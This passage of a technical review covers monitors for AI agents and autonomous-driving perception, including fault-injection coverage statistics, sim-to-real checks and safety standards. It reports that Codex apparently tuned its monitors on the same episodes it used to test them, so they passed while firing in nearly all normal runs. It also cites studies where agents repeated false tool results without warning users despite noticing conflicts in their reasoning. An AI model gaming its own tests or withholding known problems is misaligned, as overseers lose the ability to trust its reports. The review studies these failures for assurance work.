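One remedy is to count how often each check applies. Cao and colleagues used the 20 normal runs to learn the usual range of contradictions for each check, and raised an alarm when the count left that range. This still missed 61 per cent of the Seaquest failures. When they also learned the usual number of confirmations, the misses fell to 15 per cent, with alarms in about 4 per cent of unchanged episodes. They chose the settings for this rule on the same data. With the settings fixed, the rule missed 11 to 20 per cent of failures on other Codex programs, but 48 per cent on programs by six other models.

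A tester can apply the same idea to any monitor made of separate checks by logging "no verdict" and "confirmed" as different results. A check that often applies in the golden runs but never in the faulted ones is a warning sign, even if it never fails.

### What improved the checks and what backfired

To test whether the checks covered too little, Cao and colleagues kept the programs unchanged and added checks on statistics from the execution records. Adding statistics that had shifted when other programs ran under the same change reduced the misses from 52 to 4 per cent in Seaquest and from 48 to 20 per cent in Kangaroo. Adding the same number of unrelated statistics made almost no difference.

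Random statistics also worked if there were enough of them, which is a more practical result because nobody knows in advance which statistics will react to a future change. Eight random statistics left 25 per cent of the Seaquest failures undetected, and 32 left 4 per cent.

The agents could also improve the checks themselves. Cao and colleagues added a paragraph to the instructions explaining that the program would run unattended and that only an alarm could call the agent back for repairs. New Codex programs written with this paragraph missed 6 per cent of Seaquest failures, while new programs written without it missed 69 per cent. Alarms in unchanged episodes rose from 6 to 10 per cent.

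All 16 of these Seaquest programs checked that rescues kept happening within a time limit, which none of the standard programs did. Without these progress checks, they would have missed 70 per cent of failures, so their other checks were no better than before. In AppWorld, where no progress check is possible, Codex compared different ways of getting the same information. For example, asking an app for a filtered list should give the same result as filtering the full list. The share of failures missed fell from 95 per cent to zero.

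The paragraph barely helped three open models. They still missed 84 to 100 per cent of AppWorld failures, so their developers could not rely on a better explanation alone.

When Cao and colleagues told Codex to write a monitor with broad coverage, recording every kind of object and the range of every number, the monitor missed no Seaquest failure but fired in 99.8 per cent of unchanged episodes. This is probably because a few runs rarely show the full range of a quantity. If a monitor learns the range of one continuous quantity from ten runs, the next run has a 2 in 11 chance of falling outside it. With 30 independent quantities, more than 99 per cent of normal runs would set off at least one alarm.

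A further instruction warned Codex about this and told it to test the monitor on held-out normal episodes. The result was still 99.6 per cent. Every monitor had passed its final test without an alarm, usually on about six episodes. A monitor that fires in 90 per cent of normal episodes would have about a one-in-a-million chance of passing six new ones, so Codex had almost certainly tuned the monitors on the episodes it used to test them.

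### Blind changes and the authors' own

Separate Codex sessions wrote 16 of the 25 Seaquest changes "blind", without access to the programs or their results. Cao and colleagues wrote the other nine. The checks missed 65 of 111 failures (59 per cent) under the blind changes and 22 of 57 (39 per cent) under the other nine.

One possible reason is that the instructions told the agent to check what actions cost and achieve, and several of the authors' changes affected these things. They altered the cost of diving or picking up a diver, or swapped the controls.

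The size of the difference is uncertain, though, because two blind changes account for 34 of the 65 misses. One made divers flee from the submarine, and the other let its torpedoes kill them. Without these two changes, the checks missed 31 of 71 failures, or 44 per cent. The difference was even larger for new programs, at 69 against 38 per cent, but they were tested on the same 25 changes, so this does not show that other blind changes would be equally hard to detect.

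The blind sessions also used the agent that wrote the programs, so it may have overlooked some of the same weaknesses both times. The authors' changes provide a partial check. Programs whose instructions explained the purpose of the alarm missed only 4 per cent of failures under those changes, so their good results did not depend on Codex having written the test.

### Whether an alarm would have helped

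Codex repaired 69 of the 77 failures that had raised no alarm under a second set of Seaquest changes, all 37 such failures in service autoscaling and all 55 in AppWorld. These figures include programs that had no checks.

Cao and colleagues then replayed ten-day deployments in which the environment changed before the fourth day and the first alarm started a repair session with the agent. Without repair, failing Seaquest programs achieved 35 per cent of what they would have achieved in an unchanged world. They achieved 46 per cent when their own checks triggered the repair and 81 per cent when the general monitor did. A perfect repairer would have raised the 46 per cent figure by only one percentage point.

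In the earlier robot-arm study, by contrast, stopping on an alarm never worked better than ignoring it. In this study, the repairs were effective, and unnecessary ones did little harm. In service autoscaling, the general monitor opened a repair session in 83 per cent of changed deployments, about twice as often as the programs' own checks. It remained the better choice as long as each session was counted as a loss of less than 3.7 days of successful work. The trade-off could be very different for a car that brakes hard at every alarm.

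### How far the results apply to perception faults

Outside Seaquest, the results come from few programs and few changes. Even in Seaquest, five of the 25 changes caused 187 of the 295 failures in the full set of programs, which includes those without checks. Cao and colleagues pooled the standard programs of all models and calculated 95 per cent intervals for the share of missed failures, allowing for chance differences in both programs and changes. The lower end of the interval was 40 per cent in Seaquest, 44 per cent in service autoscaling, 8 per cent in Kangaroo and 73 per cent in AppWorld, the only one above half.

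Most of the changes are also not perception errors. When divers flee, the program still receives their true positions, just as a car's perception may correctly report a vehicle sliding on ice. A few changes do resemble sensor faults. In service autoscaling, one change delayed the measurements by two minutes and another reported idle capacity instead of the processor's load. In Craftax, one change showed creatures and terrain as they had been six steps earlier.

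AppWorld is the closest match to perception faults because its changes altered the apps' answers to the program. One change swapped the sender and receiver in a list of payments, which resembles a wrong label in a car's object list. The programs' checks did worst in this domain. That comparison has limits, because Cao and colleagues settled on their definition of failure for AppWorld only after two earlier definitions had produced too few failures. They then fixed the definition before testing 16 new programs, whose checks missed 95 per cent of failures.

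### When the model is still running

A frozen program can detect a change only through its checks, whereas an agent that calls a model at every step could notice one as it works. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested such agents on computer tasks after changing something that a successful solution relied on, for instance by making a folder read-only. They kept a change only if the old solution failed and an adapted one succeeded. Average success fell by 16.5 to 30.7 percentage points across three sets of tasks. The agents often came across evidence of the change but did not work out what had caused it.

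Other researchers corrupt what the agent observes. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) altered the results that tools, such as a travel-booking service, returned to six models. The agents treated an explicit error message as a problem in 91.3 per cent of runs, but a plausible wrong value in 58.8 per cent. They also reported a problem in 26.8 per cent of comparable fault-free runs. Correcting for these false alarms with Hong's formula gives detection rates of about 88 per cent for error messages and 44 per cent for wrong values. Giving two of the models an extra instruction to check every result did not improve detection.

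An agent's reasoning can mention a problem that its answer leaves out. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models false search results, document summaries and calculations. On average, the agents repeated the false content in 68.0 per cent of cases for search results, 40.1 per cent for summaries and 35.5 per cent for calculations. When they repeated a false search result or calculation, only 4.2 per cent of their answers warned the user. Yet for two of the models, the reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88 to 96 per cent of the runs in which they repeated a false calculation. A monitor that read the reasoning might have caught many of these cases.

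Before scoring such a case as ignored evidence, the tester has to confirm that the agent received the evidence in time to use it. In one fault from *SSCBench*, by He, Dong and colleagues (2026), a tool reports that it has changed a flight booking when it has not, and the agent can discover this only by looking the booking up again. Across all the faults in the paper, the agent relied on the false information and also received evidence against it in 44 runs. The evidence arrived before the agent first used the affected information in only 17 of those runs.

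Compulsory checks can help agents recover from faulty tool results. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) corrupted one tool result per run in *When Tools Lie*, a small study of 31 mathematics problems. A compulsory check raised the accuracy of the weaker of two models from 72.4 to 100 per cent. When a separate reviewer was optional, the agents used it in only 7 of 54 corrupted runs. The compulsory check had an easy task, though, because the fault affected only one call. In 11 of 55 runs, the agent got the right value by repeating the call. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) also corrupted later calls and found that agents could check a result and still adopt the wrong answer.

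Of these studies, *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to injecting perception faults. The researchers tested models that operate computers using a screenshot and a text description of the same screen, and edited the text to contradict the screenshot. When a model could read an item correctly from the screenshot alone, it still followed the false text in 30 to 75 per cent of cases, depending on the model. In longer tasks, models recovered from a single false belief at the first step at most 3 per cent of the time.

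These models had two conflicting sources, and a monitor that compares sources should fire in that situation. Of the four remedies Zhang and colleagues tried, only a separate consistency check reduced both task errors and actions based on the false text. The check made the model read the screen again when the two sources disagreed.

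## How much detection coverage a campaign can establish

Detection coverage is a conditional probability:

C = P(alarm before the deadline | relevant fault)

The bar means "given that". In the earlier example of an 800-run campaign, 120 injected faults were dangerous and 72 of them set off an alarm in time, so the estimate of C is 60 per cent. With only 120 cases, the 95 per cent interval is wide, from about 51 to 69 per cent. It applies to faults on the road only if they resemble those 120, which cannot be confirmed from the campaign's own results.

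Designers of fault-tolerant computers introduced the idea of coverage in the 1960s. A spare processor helps only if the computer detects that the working one has failed, so a reliability model that assumes the switch to the spare always works is too optimistic. Bouricius, Carter and Schneider made coverage a parameter of such models in 1969. *Trends in Reliability Modeling Technology for Fault Tolerant Systems* (Bavuso, 1979) traces the probabilistic concept back to Roth and colleagues in 1967.

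Bavuso counts a fault as covered only if the computer detects it, works out which unit is faulty and recovers. If a monitor fires in time for 95 per cent of dangerous faults, and the car's response then succeeds in 90 per cent of those cases, coverage of dangerous faults by that standard is 85.5 per cent. A tester should therefore state whether a coverage figure includes the response.

Arlat, Costes and colleagues (1993), in *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, treat coverage as a function of time:

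C(t) = P(T ≤ t), estimated by N(t)/n

T is the time from the fault to its detection, n is the number of experiments, and N(t) is the number in which detection came within time t. The curve of N(t)/n rises and then levels off below 100 per cent, because some faults never set off an alarm. In the example campaign it levels off at 75 per cent, since 90 of the 120 dangerous faults eventually set off an alarm. Each run of a car has its own deadline, so the tester compares T with that run's deadline instead of one fixed t. If a run ends without an alarm, the tester can't tell whether one would have come later. Arlat and Crouzet (1996), in *Estimation of time-dependent coverage*, point out that a system's dependability is sensitive to how quickly it covers faults as well as to how many it covers, while most earlier estimates dealt only with the final level.

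### What a campaign without misses proves

Suppose the monitor detects every relevant fault in a campaign. The miss rate m = 1 − C may still be above zero. If the n runs are independent, the chance of seeing no misses is

P(no misses) = (1 − m)ⁿ

The largest miss rate that is still compatible with a clean result, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 0.05:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

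The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If the monitor detects all 300 injected faults, the bound is 0.99 per cent, so it might still miss about one relevant fault in a hundred. If its true miss rate were above the bound, fewer than 5 per cent of such campaigns would detect every fault. At 99 per cent confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05 and the bound rises to 1.5 per cent.

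The usual interval, the estimate plus or minus two standard errors, is unusable when the monitor misses no faults. The estimated standard error is then zero, so the interval contains only a detection rate of 100%, whether the campaign had 300 runs or three.

The next table shows how many independent runs a tester needs to claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the miss rate is at most 1 per cent. A single miss increases the number of runs needed.

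| Misses in the campaign | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

The tester has to fix the number of runs beforehand. Someone who plans 299 runs, sees a miss and then carries on to 473 has given the monitor two chances to pass, so the confidence is lower than 95 per cent.

Only relevant faults count towards n. In the example campaign, 120 of the 400 injected faults were dangerous, so at that rate a tester would need to inject about 1,000 faults to get 300 dangerous ones. Arlat and colleagues likewise exclude experiments in which the injected fault never produces an error.

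### Why frames and repeated seeds add little

A 30-second run at ten frames a second contains 300 frames. If fog hides a truck and the monitor fires in every frame, the log records 300 correct detections, but they all concern one truck in one bank of fog. Whatever made the monitor succeed in one frame was almost certainly still present in the next.

Survey statisticians have a formula for this kind of clustering:

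effective number = n / (1 + (k − 1) · r)

Here n is the total number of frames, k is the number of frames in each run, and r is the correlation between results within a run. Ten runs of 300 frames give n = 3,000. If r is 0.5, those frames provide only about as much information as 20 independent observations, and the bound on the miss rate rises from 0.1 to about 14 per cent. It is safer to count runs instead of frames, because the formula is only a rough guide when there are no misses, and the tester would have to guess r, which cannot be estimated from a log in which every frame has the same result.

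Even counting runs may overstate the evidence. Two runs of a scenario with the same random seed are near copies, and runs with different seeds still share the road, the fault and the moment it begins. Suppose a tester draws six scenarios at random and runs each 50 times without a miss. The 300 runs are good evidence about those six scenarios, but they count as only six observations of scenarios in general. By the rule for six observations, the monitor could still fail in up to 39 per cent of scenarios. Running fifty scenarios with six seeds each would take the same computing time and reduce that figure to about 6 per cent. Arlat and colleagues avoid the problem by randomly drawing a new combination of fault and system activity for each experiment from the combinations expected in operation.

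Another tempting way to save runs is to test two redundant perception systems separately and multiply their failure rates. If each fails with probability p per frame and the failures have a correlation ρ, the probability that both fail together is

p² + ρ · p · (1 − p)

Suppose the goal is to show a joint failure rate of one in 100 million frames. Testing this directly takes about 300 million clean, independent frames. If the two systems failed independently, each could fail once in 10,000 frames, and 30,000 clean frames per system would be enough. With a correlation of just 0.01, each may fail only about once in a million frames, so the test needs 3 million clean frames per system. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) makes this argument and finds that a correlation of 0.01, which it calls extremely weak, limits the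 saving to a factor of about 100. For the safety targets it considers, the test would still need billions of frames.

### Weighting the classes of fault

A campaign that injects faults in their natural proportions will contain few rare ones. Testers therefore often divide the faults into classes, or strata, inject enough of each, and combine the results:

C = Σᵢ wᵢ · cᵢ

where cᵢ is the coverage measured in class i and wᵢ is that class's share of the relevant faults in operation. Powell, Cukier and Arlat (1996), in *On stratified sampling for high coverage estimations*, compare this with drawing from all faults at once. Cukier, Arlat and Powell (1998), in *Frequentist and Bayesian Coverage Estimations for Stratified Fault-Injection*, add Bayesian estimates, which combine the results with a prior distribution for the coverage.

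The next table applies two sets of weights to the same campaign.

| Class of fault | Detected in time | First weights | Second weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden loss of a sensor | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Intermittent dropouts | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Slow drift | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| **Overall coverage** | | **0.928** | **0.726** |

The monitor and its test results are the same in both columns. If each detection rate comes from 200 independent runs, the sampling uncertainty is about 0.015 in the first total and 0.02 in the second. The totals differ by 0.2, so further runs would make both more precise but wouldn't help to choose between them. Choosing requires data on how often each kind of fault occurs on the road.

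Both totals also assume that the three classes include every relevant fault. Suppose instead that a share u of real faults belongs to no tested class. The campaign contains no information about the monitor's coverage of those faults, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The overall coverage then lies between

(1 − u) · C and (1 − u) · C + u

With u = 0.1 and the first set of weights, the single figure of 0.928 becomes a range from 0.835 to 0.935. The range is always u wide, so adding runs of the classes already tested doesn't narrow it. The tester can narrow it only by testing the missing class or by showing that its share is below a tenth.

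Estimates for small strata are also uncertain. *The missing link* (2021) builds a safety case for a perception component and uses recorded street scenes from the KITTI dataset to estimate how often it misperceives a car ahead. The measured error rate was 0.052 in 1,479 ordinary frames and 0.045 in 67 crowded ones. Because there were so few crowded frames, their upper bound at 99 per cent confidence was 0.110, compared with 0.067 for the ordinary frames. The crowded rate reflects only three errors, and the reported bound matches the standard-error formula, which is unreliable for so few events. An exact calculation gives a bound of about 0.14. These are error rates for perception without a monitor, but a monitor's coverage in a rarely tested class would be just as uncertain.

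The weights must be shares of failures rather than shares of driving time. Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, warn against confusing the two in their analysis of checkers, components that look for errors in another component's output. Suppose the sun is low for 2 per cent of driving. Perception fails dangerously in one run in 100 in low sun and in one in 10,000 otherwise, while the monitor's coverage is 40 per cent in low sun and 95 per cent otherwise. Weighting by driving time gives a coverage of 94 per cent. But two thirds of the dangerous failures happen in low sun, so the true figure is 58 per cent. Here the mistake overstates the monitor's coverage, but Popov and Strigini show that in general it can make the estimate too high or too low, so the result can't be used as a safe lower limit.

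### What a change of perception software does to the figure

Popov and Strigini argue that a checker's coverage depends on which errors the checked component makes and how often the environment provokes them. If either changes, the same checker can have any coverage between 0 and 1. They consider such extremes unlikely, but object that published coverage figures usually come without any argument about how inaccurate they might be in a new setting.

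Retraining the object detector can invalidate the campaign, even if the surprise detector is unchanged. Suppose the old object detector makes 100 dangerous errors in a million kilometres and the surprise detector catches 90 of them. Retraining removes 80 of the errors that the surprise detector used to catch and introduces 5 new ones that it misses. The object detector now makes only 25 dangerous errors over the same distance, but the surprise detector's coverage has fallen from 90 to 40 per cent and the number of errors it misses has risen from 10 to 15.

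Popov and Strigini describe a case where measured coverage probably does carry over. Cosmic rays occasionally flip bits in a computer's memory. Engineers can expose the computer to stronger radiation with the same mix of particles and the same spread across the hardware. Faults then occur more often, but there is no reason to think the kinds of fault change, as long as a second fault rarely occurs while the computer is still handling the first.

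Testers can't adjust software design faults this way, so they have to invent faults and insert them instead. How well a monitor detects invented faults may be unrelated to how well it detects real ones. Popov and Strigini see no reason why the best of several products could not rank worst in a comparison based on inserted faults. They still consider such faults useful for debugging and as a minimum test that any competent design should pass.

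### Why learned perception makes the list of faults endless

Gaps in a network's training are design faults that are harder to list than most. A memory chip has a known number of bits, each of which can be stuck or flipped, so an engineer can write down a fault model and count the faults in it. A pedestrian detector has no comparable specification. Ferreira and colleagues explain that networks learn the task from examples, so nobody has written down the limits of correct behaviour, and that the space of possible images is too large to validate in full.

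Their survey sorts the inputs that cause perception errors into several groups. Some are ordinary images. Others contain objects of a kind the network never learned, such as a dog when the network has no "dog" label, or are degraded by a faulty sensor or bad weather. In another group, familiar objects look or behave unusually, as when a detector trained in summer encounters people in winter coats. The last group consists of deliberate attacks, such as lines painted on the road to imitate a lane marking. A campaign that corrupts images with noise, blur and rain samples mainly the degraded images, so the other groups count toward u, the untested share.

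The frequencies of perception errors are also unknown. A hardware manufacturer can count failed parts that customers send back, while a misperception usually leaves no trace unless it leads to an incident. The probability of an error also depends on the scene. "Misses a pedestrian" is one entry in a fault list, but its probability varies with the pedestrian's clothes, distance, pose and background, and the same details may affect the monitor. An average over pedestrians can hide a group for which both perception and the monitor fail.

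Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that experience will gradually exhaust the rare cases, because difficult driving situations seem to follow a "fat-tailed" distribution, in which rare kinds of event together make up a substantial share of the total. In their example, from San Francisco, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian, who ended up beneath a self-driving Cruise taxi. The taxi then dragged the pedestrian several yards. They ask whether any test set would have included this.

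The Good–Turing estimate gives a rough idea of the size of the tail. It puts the probability that the next fault is of a kind never seen before at approximately the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of faults observed. If engineers have collected 1,000 perception faults and 80 kinds appear only once, about 8 per cent of future faults will be of kinds they haven't seen. As the collection grows, this share drops towards zero quickly if the tail is thin and slowly if it is fat. The estimate depends on how finely the engineers divide faults into kinds, and it leaves out faults that nobody notices, so u could be larger.

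### Counts that testers use in place of coverage

The real distribution of faults is unknown, so testers often report a different quantity that they can calculate exactly. Several such quantities also have "coverage" in their names.

| Measure | What it counts | What a score of 100 per cent leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | The share of a network's artificial neurons that at least one test input activates | Whether the network's answers were right and whether the monitor fired |
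| Scenario coverage | The share of listed conditions, or combinations of them, that the tests include | Conditions missing from the list, and differences within each condition |
| Mutation score | The share of deliberately altered programs or networks that the tests expose | Whether real faults resemble the alterations |

Neuron coverage adapts line coverage from software testing, which records the lines of code that the tests have executed. A line that no test executes could contain an undetected bug, so line coverage helps engineers find neglected parts of a program. In a network, though, each neuron contributes to the response to many different inputs, so pictures of buses, trees and blue cars might activate every neuron in a network that cannot detect red cars. Neuron coverage also measures only how the tests exercise the perception network, so a campaign could reach full coverage with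 a monitor that never fires.

Scenario coverage is more relevant because it concerns the conditions in which the car will drive, but the score depends heavily on what the tester chooses to count. For example, five factors such as weather, light, road type, traffic and speed, with four values each, form 1,024 combinations. Sixteen well-chosen tests can include every pair of values, so a report could claim 100 per cent pairwise coverage. If those 16 tests were independent random draws and the monitor missed nothing, the miss rate could still be as high as 17 per cent. Because the tests are planned rather than random, even that bound is not properly justified. In the robot-arm tests described earlier, the method that covered every listed combination revealed fewer kinds of safety failure than random sampling.

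Mutation analysis does test a detection mechanism. Engineers make small changes to a program, or to a network's weights or training data, and count how many of these "mutants" the tests expose. When a monitor replaces the tests, the score is the share of faulty networks that set off an alarm. This is detection coverage for that population of mutants, and Popov and Strigini's objection to inserted faults applies fully. The score can still show that a monitor is bad, for example if it raises no alarm for a network that has lost half of what it learned in training.

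### Changes that leave the data looking normal

Campaigns easily leave out faults that change how the system behaves without making its data look unusual. *Detection of Unknown Unknowns in Autonomous Systems* (Banerjee and Gupta, ICLR 2026) studies such cases. It defines "unknown unknowns" as situations that were absent from development and testing, and that arise from a change in the system's underlying dynamics without shifting the distribution of the data. Worn brakes might be an example. The car's speed and the position of the brake pedal both stay within their usual ranges, but the same pressure on the pedal slows the car less.

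Most anomaly detectors for data made up of several measurements recorded over time look for a shift in distribution. Banerjee and Gupta found that most public datasets for testing such detectors contain that shift, so a high score on them is little evidence that a detector can catch unknown unknowns. They built eight benchmarks whose training data include ordinary anomalies but no unknown unknowns, and whose test data include both. Existing methods did much worse on these benchmarks after they removed two scoring practices that had inflated earlier results.

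Some evaluations choose the alarm threshold on the test data. Some also use "point adjustment", which turns misses into detections using the true labels. In its usual form, a single alarm anywhere in a faulty stretch earns credit for the whole stretch. A detector that fires at random in 5 per cent of time steps has a 99.4 per cent chance of firing at least once in a faulty stretch of 100 steps, and point adjustment then credits it with all 100. Banerjee and Gupta found that when both practices were used, even untrained methods could match or beat the established detectors. Point adjustment would also hide late detections, since an alarm in the last step earns as much credit as one in the first.

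Their own method, SPIE-AD, recovers a compact mathematical model of the system from the data and checks whether the data still fit normal behaviour. It outperformed the other methods on all eight benchmarks and on six further datasets from real systems. This supports the idea behind prediction-error monitors, that a model of how one measurement leads to the next can reveal changes that a check on the values themselves would miss. However, the study deals with time series, and a camera's object detector has no short equation to recover. The people who built the benchmarks also knew what the "unknown unknowns" were. Good benchmark scores therefore show that the method can detect this sort of change, but they set no upper limit on how many unanticipated changes it would miss.

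### Why testing alone cannot support very low failure rates

Bloomfield and Rushby start from the failure rates that society demands. Catastrophic failures of a commercial aircraft must be so rare that none is expected in the life of the whole fleet, which works out to a rate of about one per billion flight hours. They think the public may expect self-driving cars to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers, which leads to a similar or stricter target.

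If a system has run for n hours without failing and engineers know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is only about 50%. Evidence that it will run for a billion hours without failing would therefore require about a billion hours of testing, or 115,000 years. Testing a thousand copies in parallel would still take more than a century.

Testing a monitor seems to avoid this problem, because fault injection removes the long wait between faults. Suppose perception fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours. To reduce unhandled failures to one in a billion hours, the monitor can miss only one dangerous fault in a million. By the rule of three, a tester needs 3 million runs without a miss to demonstrate that rate. At 30 seconds per run, a thousand simulators working in real time could finish in just over a day.

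Computing power is therefore no longer the main obstacle. Bloomfield and Rushby list conditions that apply even to modest claims, such as one failure in 1,000 demands. The tests must randomly sample operating situations in the proportions in which they occur. The test environment must reproduce the real one, and the rule for judging whether each test succeeded must be correct. Nobody knows the right proportions for 3 million injected perception faults. An untested share of one fault in a million would use up the whole allowance.

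For conventional systems, Bloomfield and Rushby also use evidence from outside the test. Engineers examine the design and the way the software was built until they have justified confidence that it contains no faults. If that confidence is 95 per cent, Bloomfield and Rushby write, n hours without a failure are enough to expect another 10n. A worst-case calculation supports this. Failures can occur only if a fault is present, which has a 5 per cent chance before the test. If the fault causes failures at a constant rate, a high rate would probably have produced one during the test, and a low rate probably won't produce one soon. Even at the worst rate in between, the chance of a failure is at most about 1.3 per cent in the next n hours and 3.6 per cent in the next 10n.

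This makes it possible to build up evidence in stages, which Bloomfield and Rushby call bootstrapping. A test of 10,000 hours supports 100,000 hours of service by a small first fleet, and that service supports a larger fleet the following year. Philip Koopman, a researcher on the safety of self-driving cars, criticises bootstrapping that rests on tests and experience alone, but accepts it when it starts from justified confidence. The first users run a greater risk than later ones, but Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the risk is acceptable at every stage.

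Learned perception lacks that starting point, because its developers arrive at its behaviour by experiment and nobody understands the resulting weights well enough to be 95 per cent confident that they contain no dangerous gap. The same is true of a surprise detector that is itself a neural network. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore make the strongest claim for the simple emergency backup, which engineers can examine in the traditional way. As in the earlier calculation, the monitor reduces how reliable the backup must be. If the target is one unhandled failure in a billion hours and the monitor handles 99 per cent of dangerous faults, the backup can fail once in 10,000 demands.

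Nuclear power stations use a similar layered arrangement. An operational system runs the plant, a limitation system acts to keep it within safe bounds, and a separate shutdown system stops it if that fails. The safety claim depends on the shutdown system. The limitation system makes shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive, less frequent. A surprise detector in a car has much the same role as the limitation system, and for that role a coverage of 90 or 99 per cent is useful, even if testing could never establish 99.9999 per cent.

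It is hard to find a backup that is simple enough to verify and still copes with real traffic. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using several, each for a narrow set of conditions. One might use radar and emergency braking in dense traffic, while another might look further ahead on a motorway and adjust the speed. Some component must then recognise which conditions apply, and it needs strong assurance as well.

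### What the safety standards ask for

The road-vehicle standards reflect the difference between faults that engineers can list and those they cannot. ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. It uses a measure similar to detection coverage called diagnostic coverage, which is the share of a hardware element's failure rate that safety mechanisms detect or control. For the most critical functions, it sets a target of 99 per cent for the single-point fault metric, which counts hardware faults that are either harmless or controlled by a safety mechanism. Such a target makes sense for hardware because manufacturers have failure rates they can use to weight the faults.

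ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as a camera system failing to recognise an overturned truck. Developers who follow it classify scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, reduce the hazardous ones, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the experiments behind such arguments as often massive but incomplete, and mention critics who would add mathematical proof where possible. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, extends the approach to AI components in road vehicles, with a safety argument that covers the training data, the development process and monitoring in service.

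UL 4600, whose third edition dates from 2023, applies to autonomous products more generally. It requires a structured safety case, but developers choose and defend the numerical targets themselves. It also sets extensive requirements for safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether the claims in the safety case still hold. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a car that should keep one metre away from pedestrians. Frequent violations by one car may be caused by a dirty sensor, while frequent violations across the fleet suggest that the design or the safety case is wrong.

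A developer could define an indicator for missed alarms in the same way. If a parked truck first appears in the object list when the car is 20 metres away, the truck must already have been on the road when the car was 40 metres away. Software could go back through the log, find the frames in which perception should have detected the truck, and check whether the monitor fired. The count of missed alarms would leave out objects that perception never detects. But it would come from faults that occurred on real roads, in their natural proportions, and could help correct the weights that a campaign has to assume.

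## Checking that simulator results hold on the real system

The coverage calculations in the last section treated each simulated alarm as one that would also occur on the real system. But a monitor reads sensor data, and simulated data differ from real data even when there is no fault. A monitor that catches 95 per cent of simulated faults may therefore catch more or fewer of the same faults on the road, and its false-alarm rate may also change.

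### How a result can fail to carry over

A monitor trained on real images may score rendered images as anomalous whether or not they contain a fault. For example, an autoencoder trained on real street images may reconstruct every simulated frame poorly and raise an alarm throughout the run. It will then catch every injected fault, but it will also raise alarms in the golden (fault-free) runs. A monitor trained in a simulator can have the same problem when it first receives real images. Testers can detect the problem without injecting faults by driving the same route in the simulator and in the real car and comparing the monitor's scores.

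Changing only the simulator can raise a detector's false-alarm rate. In *Neural Fidelity Calibration for Informative Sim-to-Real Adaptation* (2025), researchers trained an anomaly detector for robots in one physics simulator and set its threshold so that 1 per cent of normal data would exceed it. In another simulator, the false-alarm rate stayed near 1 per cent on flat ground but reached 7 per cent on rough ground. The detector still flagged at least 96 per cent of anomalous episodes, so the detection rate alone would not have revealed the increase in false alarms.

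Differences between simulation and reality can also affect monitors that read object lists instead of images. Cheng and colleagues warn that the internal signals their FusionMonitor reads may be distributed differently in a real car, and they have not yet tested it on real driving data.

Real noise can also hide a fault that was easy to detect in a less noisy simulation. Suppose a monitor predicts the distance to the vehicle ahead, and its normal errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 metres in the simulator. With a threshold of 1.5 metres, it fires in 0.3 per cent of fault-free frames and in 99.9 per cent of frames with a 3-metre fault. In the real car, the standard deviation is 1.5 metres, so with the same threshold it fires in 32 per cent of fault-free frames. Raising the threshold to 4.5 metres brings false alarms back to 0.3 per cent, but the monitor then catches the 3-metre fault in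 only 16 per cent of frames.

This problem appears in the data as a wider spread of scores in real fault-free drives. To measure how much it reduces detection, the tester can inject the same error into simulated and real recordings and compare the detection rates at equal false-alarm rates. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (2026) proposes plotting a system's performance against increasing noise and delay, and checking whether designs rank differently in simulation and reality. Monitors did rank differently on MarMot's physical rover and in a simulator, although those tests also differed in other ways.

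Object detectors have a similar problem with thresholds. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) discusses two studies that tuned confidence thresholds on data like the training data and then applied them to different data. In one, most of the detector's errors were missed objects. In the other, recalibration made the confidence scores more reliable in fog, but the detector still located objects less accurately. Neither method guarantees a miss rate under the new conditions.

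An injected artefact may be easier to detect than the real fault it imitates. A program that covers part of an image may set every pixel in the patch to zero and leave a sharp edge, while real mud on a lens is out of focus and lets some light through. A monitor that responds to the sharp edge will do well in simulation but badly on the road. To check for this, the tester can put real mud on a real lens, inject a patch that causes the same perception error, and compare how often the monitor fires. The tester can also inject the patch where it hides nothing important. If the monitor fires just as often there, it is probably responding to the patch itself.

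*SENSE-VAD* (2026), a set of driving videos for testing anomaly detectors, takes most of its anomalies from the CARLA simulator, so a model could score well by learning to recognize CARLA's graphics. To prevent this, the dataset also includes real videos of both normal driving and staged anomalies, such as a person behaving erratically near a road. If all the real videos were normal, a model could still separate them from the simulated anomalies by the graphics alone.

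### From recorded data to a real car

Injecting faults into recorded real data avoids rendered images and keeps the sensor's own noise. An early tool did this in 2019 for Visteon's DriveCore, a central computer for automated driving. The tool's developers wanted to test the safety monitoring on real data because simulators often assume ideal sensors. The data still contains artefacts from the injection, and the car in a recording cannot react to a fault or an alarm.

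Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects the car's real control computer to a simulated world. The rig in *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025) includes a real control unit, a steering wheel and pedals. Testers inject faults through the CAN bus, the network that carries signals between a car's control units, so they don't have to modify the software under test.

Such rigs can reveal timing effects that don't appear in an ordinary simulation. In Yuan and Kurdahi's rig, perception can put slightly late sensor data back in order, but longer delays count as dropped frames. A long enough delay fault therefore becomes a dropout, and a monitor that recognises late data may respond differently to missing data.

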